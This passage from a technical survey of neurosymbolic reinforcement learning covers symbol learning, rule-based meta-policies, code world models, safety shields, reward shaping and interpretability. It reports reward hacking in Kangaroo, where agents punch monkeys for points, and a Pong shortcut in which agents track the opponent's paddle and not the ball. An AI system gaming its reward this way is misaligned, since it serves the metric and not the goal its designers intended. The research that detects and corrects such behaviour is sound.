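A simulated playroom shows how much this can simplify a problem. The agent has 20 skills and observes 33 numbers. Its goal is to make a toy monkey cry out, which happens if a ball hits a bell while music is playing in the dark. The music button works only with the light on, so the agent has to turn on the light, start the music, turn off the light and throw the ball. Konidaris and colleagues built the symbols by hand, and a standard planner solved the problem in a few milliseconds. They also extended the theory from certainty to probabilities and used it on a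 robot, which learned its own symbols from camera data, map locations and its joint angles. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

### Learning symbols from the structure of the state space

The symbols in this theory contain no variables, so what the robot learns about one cupboard doesn't apply to another. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) presents a method for learning predicates and operators with variables from a graph. Each node in the graph is a state, and each arrow is a possible move with a label such as "pick up". The nodes contain no description of the states they represent. The method fixes a maximum number of predicates, operators and objects, then uses a logic solver to search for a set of them that would generate exactly the same graph.

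Bonet and Geffner's method learned correct general operators for the blocks world, the Towers of Hanoi and a task in which a robot carries balls between rooms, each from the graph of one small problem. But the graph has to be complete, because the method treats a missing arrow as evidence that a move is impossible. Bonet and Geffner produced their graphs by listing every reachable state, which would be impractical for a robot with a camera. The method also provides no way to tell from an image whether a predicate is true. Its symbols therefore cover other objects, but the agent can't yet test them as it can test those of Konidaris and colleagues, which can't be reused for other objects.

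### NEXUS: readable rules that choose among neural skills

An agent can also use symbols to choose among its skills without planning ahead. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) introduces NEXUS, in which a *meta-policy* chooses a skill at every step and that skill's neural network chooses the action. Each skill has its own reward, and all the skills learn from every step, whichever one is in control. The network for rescuing divers can therefore learn from steps the agent spent shooting sharks.

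There are three variants, which differ only in the meta-policy. In the neural variant, it is another network, which learns the Q-value of each skill from the game's own reward. In the symbolic variant, it is a short program. The one for Seaquest amounts to this:

`if oxygen_low or all_divers_collected then surface`

`else if enemy_nearby then fight`

`else if diver_available then rescue_divers`

`else fight`

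In the mixed variant, rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network picks the allowed skill with the highest Q-value. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or the submarine is full. Replacing the network's choice with a random choice among the allowed skills lowered performance. However, the network makes the rules less informative. The agent surfaced in only about 70 percent of the steps in which the rules allowed it, so a reader can't infer from low oxygen that the agent is about to surface.

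GPT-4o proposed the skills, rewards and symbolic rules for Seaquest and Kangaroo from the games' manuals and a description of the available observations. Emunds and colleagues then revised these proposals substantially. For example, GPT-4o proposed a reward for surfacing with six divers or with low oxygen, and the researchers replaced it with a small reward for refilling the oxygen. They derived the mixed variant's rules by hand, and they wrote all the skill rewards for a third game, Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft.

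The table gives averages for the Atari games. NEXUS is based on PQN, a deep Q-learning method. "Progress" is the share of the level completed, and values above 100 presumably mean the agent continued into another level. The "safe" columns give results for versions of the games without enemies or projectiles, which the agents had not trained on.

| Agent | Seaquest return | Divers | Divers (safe) | Kangaroo return | Progress | Progress (safe) |
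|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
| BlendRL | 2139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1956 | 102% | 118% |

Reward hacking is clear in Kangaroo, where punching monkeys earns points without bringing the player closer to the joey. The mixed variant of NEXUS got further up the level than PQN or the neural variant, but had the lowest return of the three. PQN earned slightly more than the mixed variant and got about half as far. The neural variant earned twice as much as the mixed one, although its returns varied enormously across the six training runs.

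NEXUS's skills come from the same manuals as the measures of progress, which makes its advantage in progress less surprising. In Seaquest, for example, one skill's reward is the number of divers collected. To test whether the extra rewards explained the results, Emunds and colleagues gave them to a single PQN network, and in one version used the symbolic rules to decide which reward applied at each step. This network did much worse than NEXUS. The extra rewards therefore weren't enough, but the test doesn't show that readable rules made the difference. NEXUS also gives each skill its own network, and the neural variant, which has separate skills but no rules, earned about as much in Seaquest as the other two variants.

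The rules mattered more when the game changed. In Seaquest without enemies, the symbolic variant rescued 41 divers and scored 9,417 points, while the neural variant scored zero. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which stop selecting a skill when there is nothing for it to do. But in Kangaroo, removing the threats reduced the symbolic variant's progress by 32 percentage points and the neural variant's by only 12. In Crafter, NEXUS learned all five of its chosen skills, while PQN concentrated on a few. Removing the need to drink didn't hurt any of the variants.

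BlendRL beat NEXUS on almost every measure in the table, but BlendRL's rules choose individual actions and depend on detailed hand-made predicates. NEXUS needs far fewer rules. Its symbolic program for Seaquest has four branches and four conditions, while NUDGE, whose rules also choose actions, has 16 rules and 46 conditions. The NEXUS program is smaller mostly because it leaves the details to neural networks, which people can't read.

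NEXUS's rules respond to the current situation and don't predict what a skill will achieve, so giving the agent a different goal may require rewriting them. With operators, changing the goal and planning again is often enough. SCALAR, another 2026 system, by Emunds and colleagues, keeps SDRL's planner but has a language model write the operators and refine them based on the agent's attempts.

### World models written as code

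Operators describe the results of whole skills, whereas a *world model* predicts the result of each action. An agent can use a world model to test a plan before acting. Most learned world models are neural networks, but Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write one in Python. This program predicts the results of actions and a separate planner chooses which to take, while a programmatic policy chooses actions itself.

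WorldCoder's program must reproduce what the agent has experienced so far, and it must be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find a way to earn reward. Before the agent in the key-and-door game has opened the door, for instance, its experience fits both a program in which the key opens the door and one in which nothing does. Only the first is optimistic, so the agent tries the key. If the door stays shut, the program no longer fits and the language model has to revise it. WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning in grid worlds and planning tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the finished program takes little compute to run, since it doesn't call the language model.

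A single program becomes hard to write when many things happen at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore combine hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". A language model writes them from short excerpts of play. The system treats each program $i$ as a probability distribution $p_i$ over the next observation $o'$, and multiplies the distributions after raising each to the power of a weight $\theta_i$:

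$$p(o')\propto\prod_i p_i(o')^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall. A program about walking, with weight 1, gives a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to staying put. A program about walls, with weight 2, gives 0.1 to moving and 0.9 to staying put. The products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for staying put, so the combined model predicts with 90 percent probability that the player stays put. Programs that don't apply give every outcome the same probability, so they have no influence. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded observations as likely as possible, deletes programs with low weights, and repeats both steps when new experience arrives.

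Piriyakulkij and colleagues initially gave the system less than a minute of play from each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and allowed it at most 3,000 further steps. The player scored no points in the Montezuma's Revenge excerpt. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Steps in the game | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |
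| WorldCoder with planner | 3,000 or fewer | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | 3,000 or fewer | −12.3 | 100 |

PoE-World learned quickly, but it lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the key in only five of nine planning attempts in the original level and four of nine in a rearranged level for which it had no example of play. SDRL went further and opened the door, but it needed about 1.5 million steps and an expert's description of the room.

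WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly predicted that the player could fly and fire bullets. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and modelled platforms and ladders correctly, but it predicted the whole next observation exactly in only 31 percent of randomly chosen frames. That was often good enough for planning, partly because the system also learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without them, accuracy barely changed, but successful plans in the original level fell from five to two. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge a world model, since a few impossible predictions can ruin a long plan. The program's length also limits its readability, because a person can check each small law but can't easily work out what hundreds of weighted laws will predict together.

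Several systems repair their programs by testing them. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which handles games the agent can only partly see, replays recorded play through the program, returns up to 20 wrong predictions to the language model and asks for a local correction, for at most three rounds. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an earlier method that searches through a tree of possible edits. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that programs that passed its checks were exact and supported planning as well as the real rules did. However, its small language model (7 billion parameters) could not write a correct program in one piece for worlds with more than about eight interacting rules. The limit might be higher for a larger model or for one that writes the program in parts, as PoE-World does.

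Other systems connect code to a more abstract or a more detailed level. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes TheoryCoder, which plans with operators like `fetch_key` and uses Python functions to predict the individual moves. TheoryCoder's successor, in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), learns the upper-level abstractions. In *Code World Model* (2026), code tracks what is happening in a visual world, and a neural network turns the result into realistic video, which is the reverse of perception. PoE-World has to go from images to symbols, so it needs a program that finds the objects on the screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt an existing one by hand for each game.

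Testing a program against experience reveals errors only in situations the agent has met. If the agent has never stepped into the pit, a program that treats the pit as ordinary floor fits everything the agent has seen. A planner that looks for the shortest route to the door may then send the agent across the pit.

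## Rules that restrict or advise a learner

An explicit rule can keep the agent out of the pit even if its world model is wrong or its network has hardly trained. A *restriction* removes an action, which can stop the agent from moving right when it is beside the pit, however high that action's Q-value is. *Advice* only makes an action more or less likely, such as moving towards the key. The difference matters most when a rule is mistaken, because the agent can learn from experience to overcome bad advice but can't find out that an action is harmless if it can never try it.

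### Shielding

A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before training starts:

1. **Write the safety rule.** The designer writes a formula in temporal logic, such as `G ¬pit` ("never be in the pit"). Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps, which excludes goals such as "eventually reach the office". A program turns the formula into a state machine that detects violations.
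2. **Model the environment.** The designer describes what each action might lead to, leaving out probabilities and anything irrelevant to safety.
3. **Solve a game.** A program treats the task as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks the worst outcome that the model allows. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever.
4. **Filter the actions.** The shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside the winning region.

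Suppose the agent is in a corridor of six cells with the pit in cell 6. Cells 4 and 5 are icy, so the agent may slide one cell to the right whatever it does there. Elsewhere its moves work as intended. The program starts with every cell except the pit and repeatedly removes any cell where no action is sure to keep the agent in the remaining cells.

| Round | Cell removed | Reason | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
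| Start | 6 | It is the pit | 1 to 5 |
| 1 | 5 | Any move may end in cell 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Any move may end in cell 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | none | Moving left from cell 3 is safe | 1 to 3 |

The shield therefore blocks "right" in cell 3. The pit is still three cells away, but cell 3 is the last cell where the agent can be sure of avoiding it, so a rule that blocked only steps into the pit would act too late.

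Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres per second may flow in. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because another 6 litres could make the tank overflow.

The shield can go before or after the learner. If it goes before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. If it goes after, it replaces any unsafe choice, and the learner then assigns the unsafe action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Assigning the reward may teach the learner to rely on the shield. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

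Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and Seaquest. The shielded agents never broke their safety rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing before it had picked up a diver. This did not affect the agent's score.

### What the guarantee requires

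A shield provably prevents violations. The agent starts in the winning region, which contains no violations. Each state there has at least one action that keeps the agent in the region whatever happens, and the shield allows only such actions, so no violation can occur. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

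The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen. If cell 3 is also icy and the designer didn't know, the agent may slide from there towards the pit, and the proof doesn't cover this case. The symbols that the shield receives must also be correct. If a detector reports cell 2 when the agent is in cell 3, the shield will let it step onto the ice. The Seaquest experiment avoided this problem by giving the shield inputs from the simulator's internal state, although the network played from images.

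This kind of shield can also be too cautious. The model has no probabilities, so if the key lies in cell 4, the agent can never fetch it, even when the chance of a slide is one in a million.

### Shields that accept some risk

A *probabilistic shield* tries to keep the chance of disaster below a limit instead of at zero. A common design, the δ-shield, compares two probabilities. One is the lowest chance of disaster that the agent could achieve from its current state, $V_{\min}(s)$. The other is the lowest chance it could achieve after taking the proposed action, $Q_{\min}(s,a)$. The shield allows the action if

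$$\delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

With δ at 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this rule does not guarantee that the total risk stays below a chosen limit. In one example, even the safest route has a 10 percent chance of disaster. On the way, the agent can twice take a gamble that adds an immediate 10 percent chance. One gamble raises the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent, and both raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27.1 percent. The δ-shield allows each gamble, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the limit is 20 percent, the second gamble is acceptable only if the agent declined the first, so the shield has to keep a record of the agent's earlier choices.

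Even a shield with a memory can't always be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a safe button and a fatal one, and that the limit on the probability of disaster is 50 percent. A policy that presses the fatal button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that presses it in both always ends in disaster. The shield has information only about the room that the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal button in both rooms, it isn't safe, and if it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that this conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't arise for a classical shield, because the limit is zero.

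Their solution is to decide gradually which risks to allow. The shield starts with only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent tried to make, provided that even the most dangerous policy it would then permit stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and crashed 24 percent of the time without a shield. With a limit of 20 percent, a variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing, so the crash rate did not change. The new shield kept crashes to 16 percent and allowed 54 percent of the drone's choices, while a classical shield allowed 21 percent of them. In a few other tests, the δ-shield happened to stay within the limit while allowing more choices than the new shield. All these shields require the exact probabilities of the environment.

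### A shield that improves during training

A fixed shield can also hold a learner back, especially if its actions are continuous, like the force on a steering wheel. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced REVEL, which updates the shield as the agent learns. The policy combines a neural network $f$ with a simple symbolic controller $g$:

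$$h(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\phi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $P^{\#}(s,a)$ is the set of all states that action $a$ might lead to in the worst case. The set $\phi$ is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the agent can't leave it while $g$ is in control. Suppose $\phi$ is the set of positions more than 2 metres from the pit. If the network's action might leave the agent anywhere from 1.9 to 2.4 metres away, $g$ takes over.

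Proving that a neural network is safe after every update would take far too long, but REVEL never has to do it. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the network to imitate the current controller.
2. Improve the network by policy gradient, with the controller still ready to take over.
3. Fit a new controller to the improved policy, and prove that this controller is safe.

Like the trees that Bastani and colleagues verified, the controllers divide the possible states into regions, and they use one linear formula in each. In the third step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a safe formula to each part, so the controller can become more detailed over time.

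On ten control problems, REVEL explored safely in many cases where a standard method for safe learning did not, and it found better policies than methods with fixed shields. Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the controllers fall short of the best one. The bound gets worse the more often the controller takes over, because the network learns nothing from actions it didn't choose. As with other shields, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the worst-case model, which the designer must supply.

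### Shields with imperfect perception

More recent work deals with the other condition, that the shield's symbols are correct. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated robot that must follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. A neural network estimates from a camera image which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot is in. The researchers used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to make the network output a set of possible states instead of one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, as long as new images resemble those used for calibration. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

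If the set includes both "too far left" and "too far right", there may be no such action, in which case the robot gets stuck. Demanding more confidence makes the sets larger, so the robot leaves the taxiway less often but gets stuck more often. Scarbro and colleagues also couldn't yet prove that each allowed action is safe with the chosen probability, because they had calibrated the network on the states a robot visits when acting at random, and a shielded robot visits different ones.

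Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid that problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the robot visits the state. Because the data are limited, each rate is a range rather than a single number. The shield uses the history of actions and observations to work out every assessment of the robot's situation that fits these ranges. It allows an action only if, under each of these assessments, the action has at least a probability $\beta$ of being one that a shield with perfect perception would allow. If such an action keeps the robot safe with probability at least $\gamma$, then

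$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

This bound holds if the true error rates lie within the ranges, and the designer can choose how likely that is. The bound shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows, and with $\beta$ at 0.95 and $\gamma$ at 1, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36 percent.

The table shows how three shields performed in 200 simulated runs each, with $\beta$ set to minimise failures. In the second task, an agent has to avoid obstacles on a grid of 49 cells but can make only three different observations.

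| Task | Shield based on | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | History, single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | History, range for each error rate | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | History, single estimate of each error rate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | History, range for each error rate | 6% | 80% | 14% |

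Using ranges reduced failures in both tasks, but none of these shields made the agent both safe and useful. In a separate comparison on the taxiing task, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent, while the shield with ranges failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. Perception seems to be the main obstacle. On cart-pole, where a single observation almost identifies the state, every shield the researchers could run finished about 97 to 99 percent of runs safely at its best setting. They could not run the shield with ranges on cart-pole or the other larger task because it took too much computation.

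### Advice through extra reward

The oldest way to give advice is to add rewards for progress, but carelessly chosen rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent holds the key two cells from the door, reaching the door earns 10 points, and the designer adds 3 points for every step towards it. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight there earns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7 points. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 3 points on every second move, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, so the best policy is now to never reach the door.

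In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains from moving to a better state but has to pay when it moves back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

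$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

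For example, let the potential be 5 two cells from the door, 8 next to it and 0 once the door is open. The first step then earns 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 8 = 2, for a return of 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4. The return was 9 without the extra rewards, so they lowered it by 5, the potential of the starting state. The odd-looking rewards that Toro Icarte and colleagues derived from their reward machine for fetching coffee were of this kind.

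The proof holds for any potential, so even a badly chosen one leaves the best policy unchanged. But the proof doesn't cover how long the agent will take to find that policy. A good potential gives the agent useful feedback long before it reaches the door, while a bad one may send it the wrong way for much of its training.

### Rules learned on easy tasks as advice on hard ones

Advice can also act directly on the choice of action. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took rules that earlier systems had learned on easy tasks and used them to guide a deep Q-network on harder ones. In DoorKey, an agent that sees only part of a grid must find a key that matches the colour of a door, open the door and reach a goal. The rules came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. One of them was

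`pickup(X) ← key(X), samecolor(X,Y), door(Y), notcarrying`

A deep Q-network usually picks a random action with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Veronese and colleagues changed both parts. When the agent explores, actions that the rules suggest have a weight of ρ and the others have a weight of 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.8 and one suggestion among five actions, the agent picks the suggested action half the time, instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent isn't exploring, it multiplies each Q-value by

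$$1+\varepsilon\, w_a$$

where $w_a$ is the action's weight. Suppose the suggested action has a Q-value of 5 and another action has 6. When ε is 0.5, these become 5 × 1.4 = 7 and 6 × 1.1 = 6.6, so the agent follows the rule. When ε has fallen to 0.3, they become 6.2 and 6.36, and the agent trusts its own estimate. This works only while Q-values are positive, since a suggested action worth −5 would become −7. The tasks in the paper have no negative rewards.

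The researchers compared this method with an ordinary deep Q-network and with one that received rewards from a reward machine, over five runs each. On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, all three did about equally well. With two or four keys, the new method earned more than twice the return of the ordinary network. On a 16 × 16 grid, it was the only method with an acceptable return when there were one or two keys, and all three did badly with four. Checking the rules added at most about 5 percent to training time. Most of the benefit came from changing the Q-values, while the change to exploration mainly helped at the very start.

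*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the same group, adapts the idea to PPO and compares two ways of using the rules. In the first, the agent multiplies the network's probability for each suggested action by up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 2, if the network gives the only suggested action a probability of 0.2, the agent takes it with probability 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. The second method adds a term to the training objective that encourages the network to agree with the rules, without directly changing how the agent chooses actions. In the main experiments, both methods reduce the rules' influence to zero during training.

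Multiplying the probabilities worked best when success was rare. It was the only method to come close to the best possible return on the 16 × 16 grid with four keys. The added term was better for refining a policy that already succeeded sometimes. In an office task where the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, multiplying the probabilities led to faster learning at first than the added term, but the return levelled off at slightly more than 0.65. The added term gave the highest final return, although the rules covered only the coffee.

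Incomplete rules caused more trouble in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in the right order of colours. The rules were to touch red and then green. When the task also required blue and then cyan, for which there were no rules, multiplying the probabilities still gave the highest return, close to 0.6. The added term did worse than PPO without rules, possibly because it restricted exploration before the agent had learned how to succeed.

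Both papers also report that their methods beat reward machines, but this is weak evidence against giving advice through rewards. In the PPO experiments, the reward-machine agent also received a small bonus or penalty on each step, depending on whether it followed the rules. These bonuses and penalties don't cancel out as potentials do, so they can change which policy is best.

Neither paper tests deliberately false rules. The rules were mostly sensible but left out parts of the harder tasks, and the deep Q-network still did worse when ρ was close to 1. In the PPO version, as the paper points out, full confidence in the rules would turn the added term into a kind of shield. The agent then could not learn that a rule was wrong.

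## Interpretability: what can be read from a symbolic agent

Researchers recommend rules, programs, plans and reward machines partly because people can read them. But reading a policy can mean at least three things: working out what it does in every state, following one decision from state to action, or understanding what its parts stand for. Symbols help much more with some of these than with others, and evidence that people can do one is often weak evidence that they can do another.

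### Whole policies, single decisions and parts

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) applies terms from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton to decision trees. A model is *simulatable* if a person can consider all of it at once, which is possible only with small trees. It is *decomposable* if its parts have intuitive explanations, as a tree's parts do when its inputs mean something to the reader. Following a single decision is easier than simulating the whole model, because each decision uses only one path through the tree.

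Suppose a person needs ten seconds to check one test. The table compares two trees whose paths are all about equally long.

| | Tree with 10 leaves | Tree with 10,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the whole tree | 9 | 9,999 |
| Tests on one path | 3 or 4 | 13 or 14 |
| Time to follow one decision | up to 40 seconds | up to 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Time to read the whole tree | 90 seconds | about 28 hours |

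Both trees are symbolic, but only the small one is simulatable, because nobody could keep 9,999 tests in mind. Trees with thousands of tests do occur, such as the one Bastani and colleagues distilled for a simulated running robot.

Kohler and colleagues measured both kinds of effort for their distilled policies with a computer instead of human readers. They used the time the computer took to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the length of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees were easier than neural networks by the first measure, but by the second, a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure accounts for meaning. Renaming `speed` and `distance` to `x7` and `x12` would make a program harder to understand, but it would run just as fast and be slightly shorter.

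*ReShap* (2026) shows how much feature names matter. The method distils Atari-playing networks into decision trees that test only 16 unnamed numbers, which a neural network computes by compressing the screen. In one state of Ms. Pac-Man, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. This decision is easy to follow, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. When the researchers had a language model explain the decision in English, it only restated the test, writing that feature 13 "exceeded its root threshold".

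The same method gives a more meaningful tree for a lunar landing task, where the inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than a certain speed and rotating slower than a certain rate. However, the published diagram shows only the top three levels of the tree, so it describes a simpler policy than the full tree, which produced the reported scores.

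Named parts can also mislead, because a predicate's learned meaning may no longer match its name. In agents such as NEXUS, the readable part covers only the choice of skill, not what the skill does.

### The Pong shortcut

When people can read how an agent makes its decisions, they sometimes find that it is earning its reward in the wrong way. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball.

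Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose an action in three stages:

1. **Objects.** The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour. In the experiments, a separate program took this list from the game's memory.
2. **Relations.** Fixed functions compute quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
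3. **Action.** A small neural network learns to choose an action from these quantities. After training, VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

Everything the tree can test therefore has a name and a fixed definition. SCoBots broadly matched, across nine Atari games, the performance of networks trained on pixels, with some human guidance about which objects and relations to include.

The pixel networks beat the computer opponent at Pong easily. Delfosse and colleagues drew *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, to find out what the networks relied on. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked sensible, because a good player would watch the ball, keep track of their own paddle and aim past the opponent.

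The SCoBot's tree suggested a different strategy, which compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recording positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's. Two rank-based measures gave 99.5 and 96.4 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. In training, an agent that follows the opponent does about as well as one that follows the ball, so the reward does little to favor following the ball.

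Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it went on playing. The ball stayed visible, so a player who watched it would have had little trouble. Both the SCoBot and the pixel networks dropped to the level of random play. The researchers also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and the agents did worse in it too.

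The importance maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, along with two other objects. But they showed only where the network was sensitive, not how it used the information, so they were consistent with both the sensible strategy and the shortcut. The tree was more useful because it contained the comparison itself.

The tree is direct evidence only about the SCoBot, though. The evidence about the pixel networks is that they failed without a visible opponent, perhaps partly because a screen with one paddle was unlike anything in their training. The test with a motionless opponent makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because both paddles are still on the screen.

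To correct the SCoBot, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. Its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the unguided agent, so losing the shortcut did not lower its score. It won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made the ball difficult for the opponent to reach.

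The readable tree made it possible to find this shortcut, but did not stop the SCoBot from learning it, as the pixel networks had. The high score did not reveal the problem, so someone had to inspect the tree, notice the odd comparison and work out why it worked. Correcting it also required knowing that a player can do without the opponent's position, which may not be true in another game.

The discovery also depended on the vocabulary. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the properties of objects, the trees did worse on six of nine games. The neural versions of their agents did clearly worse on just one, because a network can compute a distance from those properties. Without distance as an input, a tree would have spread the comparison between the paddles over many tests, and a reader might never have noticed it.

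### Failures on easier games

Pong might have been an unusual case. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar failures in other Atari games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in a running game's memory. It offers more than 200 variations of more than 30 games, and most of the variations make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In a variation of Frostbite, the ice blocks stay still instead of drifting, and in one of Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts can't hurt the player.

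Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their games, where an agent may do worse just because the game is harder. An agent that does worse on an easier version has probably learned something other than what its designers intended.

To check that the changes made the games easier for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited participants to play 15 games and one variation of each. They give the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and its variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11 and noticeably in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell further in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

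The agents had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at normal speed. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than on the original games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20 percent. IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game at once and had a larger network than the others, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Yet its average score on the variations was still above that of a human expert. A designer might therefore still choose IMPALA for its score, or SCoBots for predictable behaviour.

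Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent that receive a list of objects. Colour changes hardly affected them. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works, such as stopping the cars, still caused large drops in the scores of object-centric agents. Although a list of objects keeps an agent from relying on the background colour, the agent can still rely on the wrong object, as the Pong case showed.

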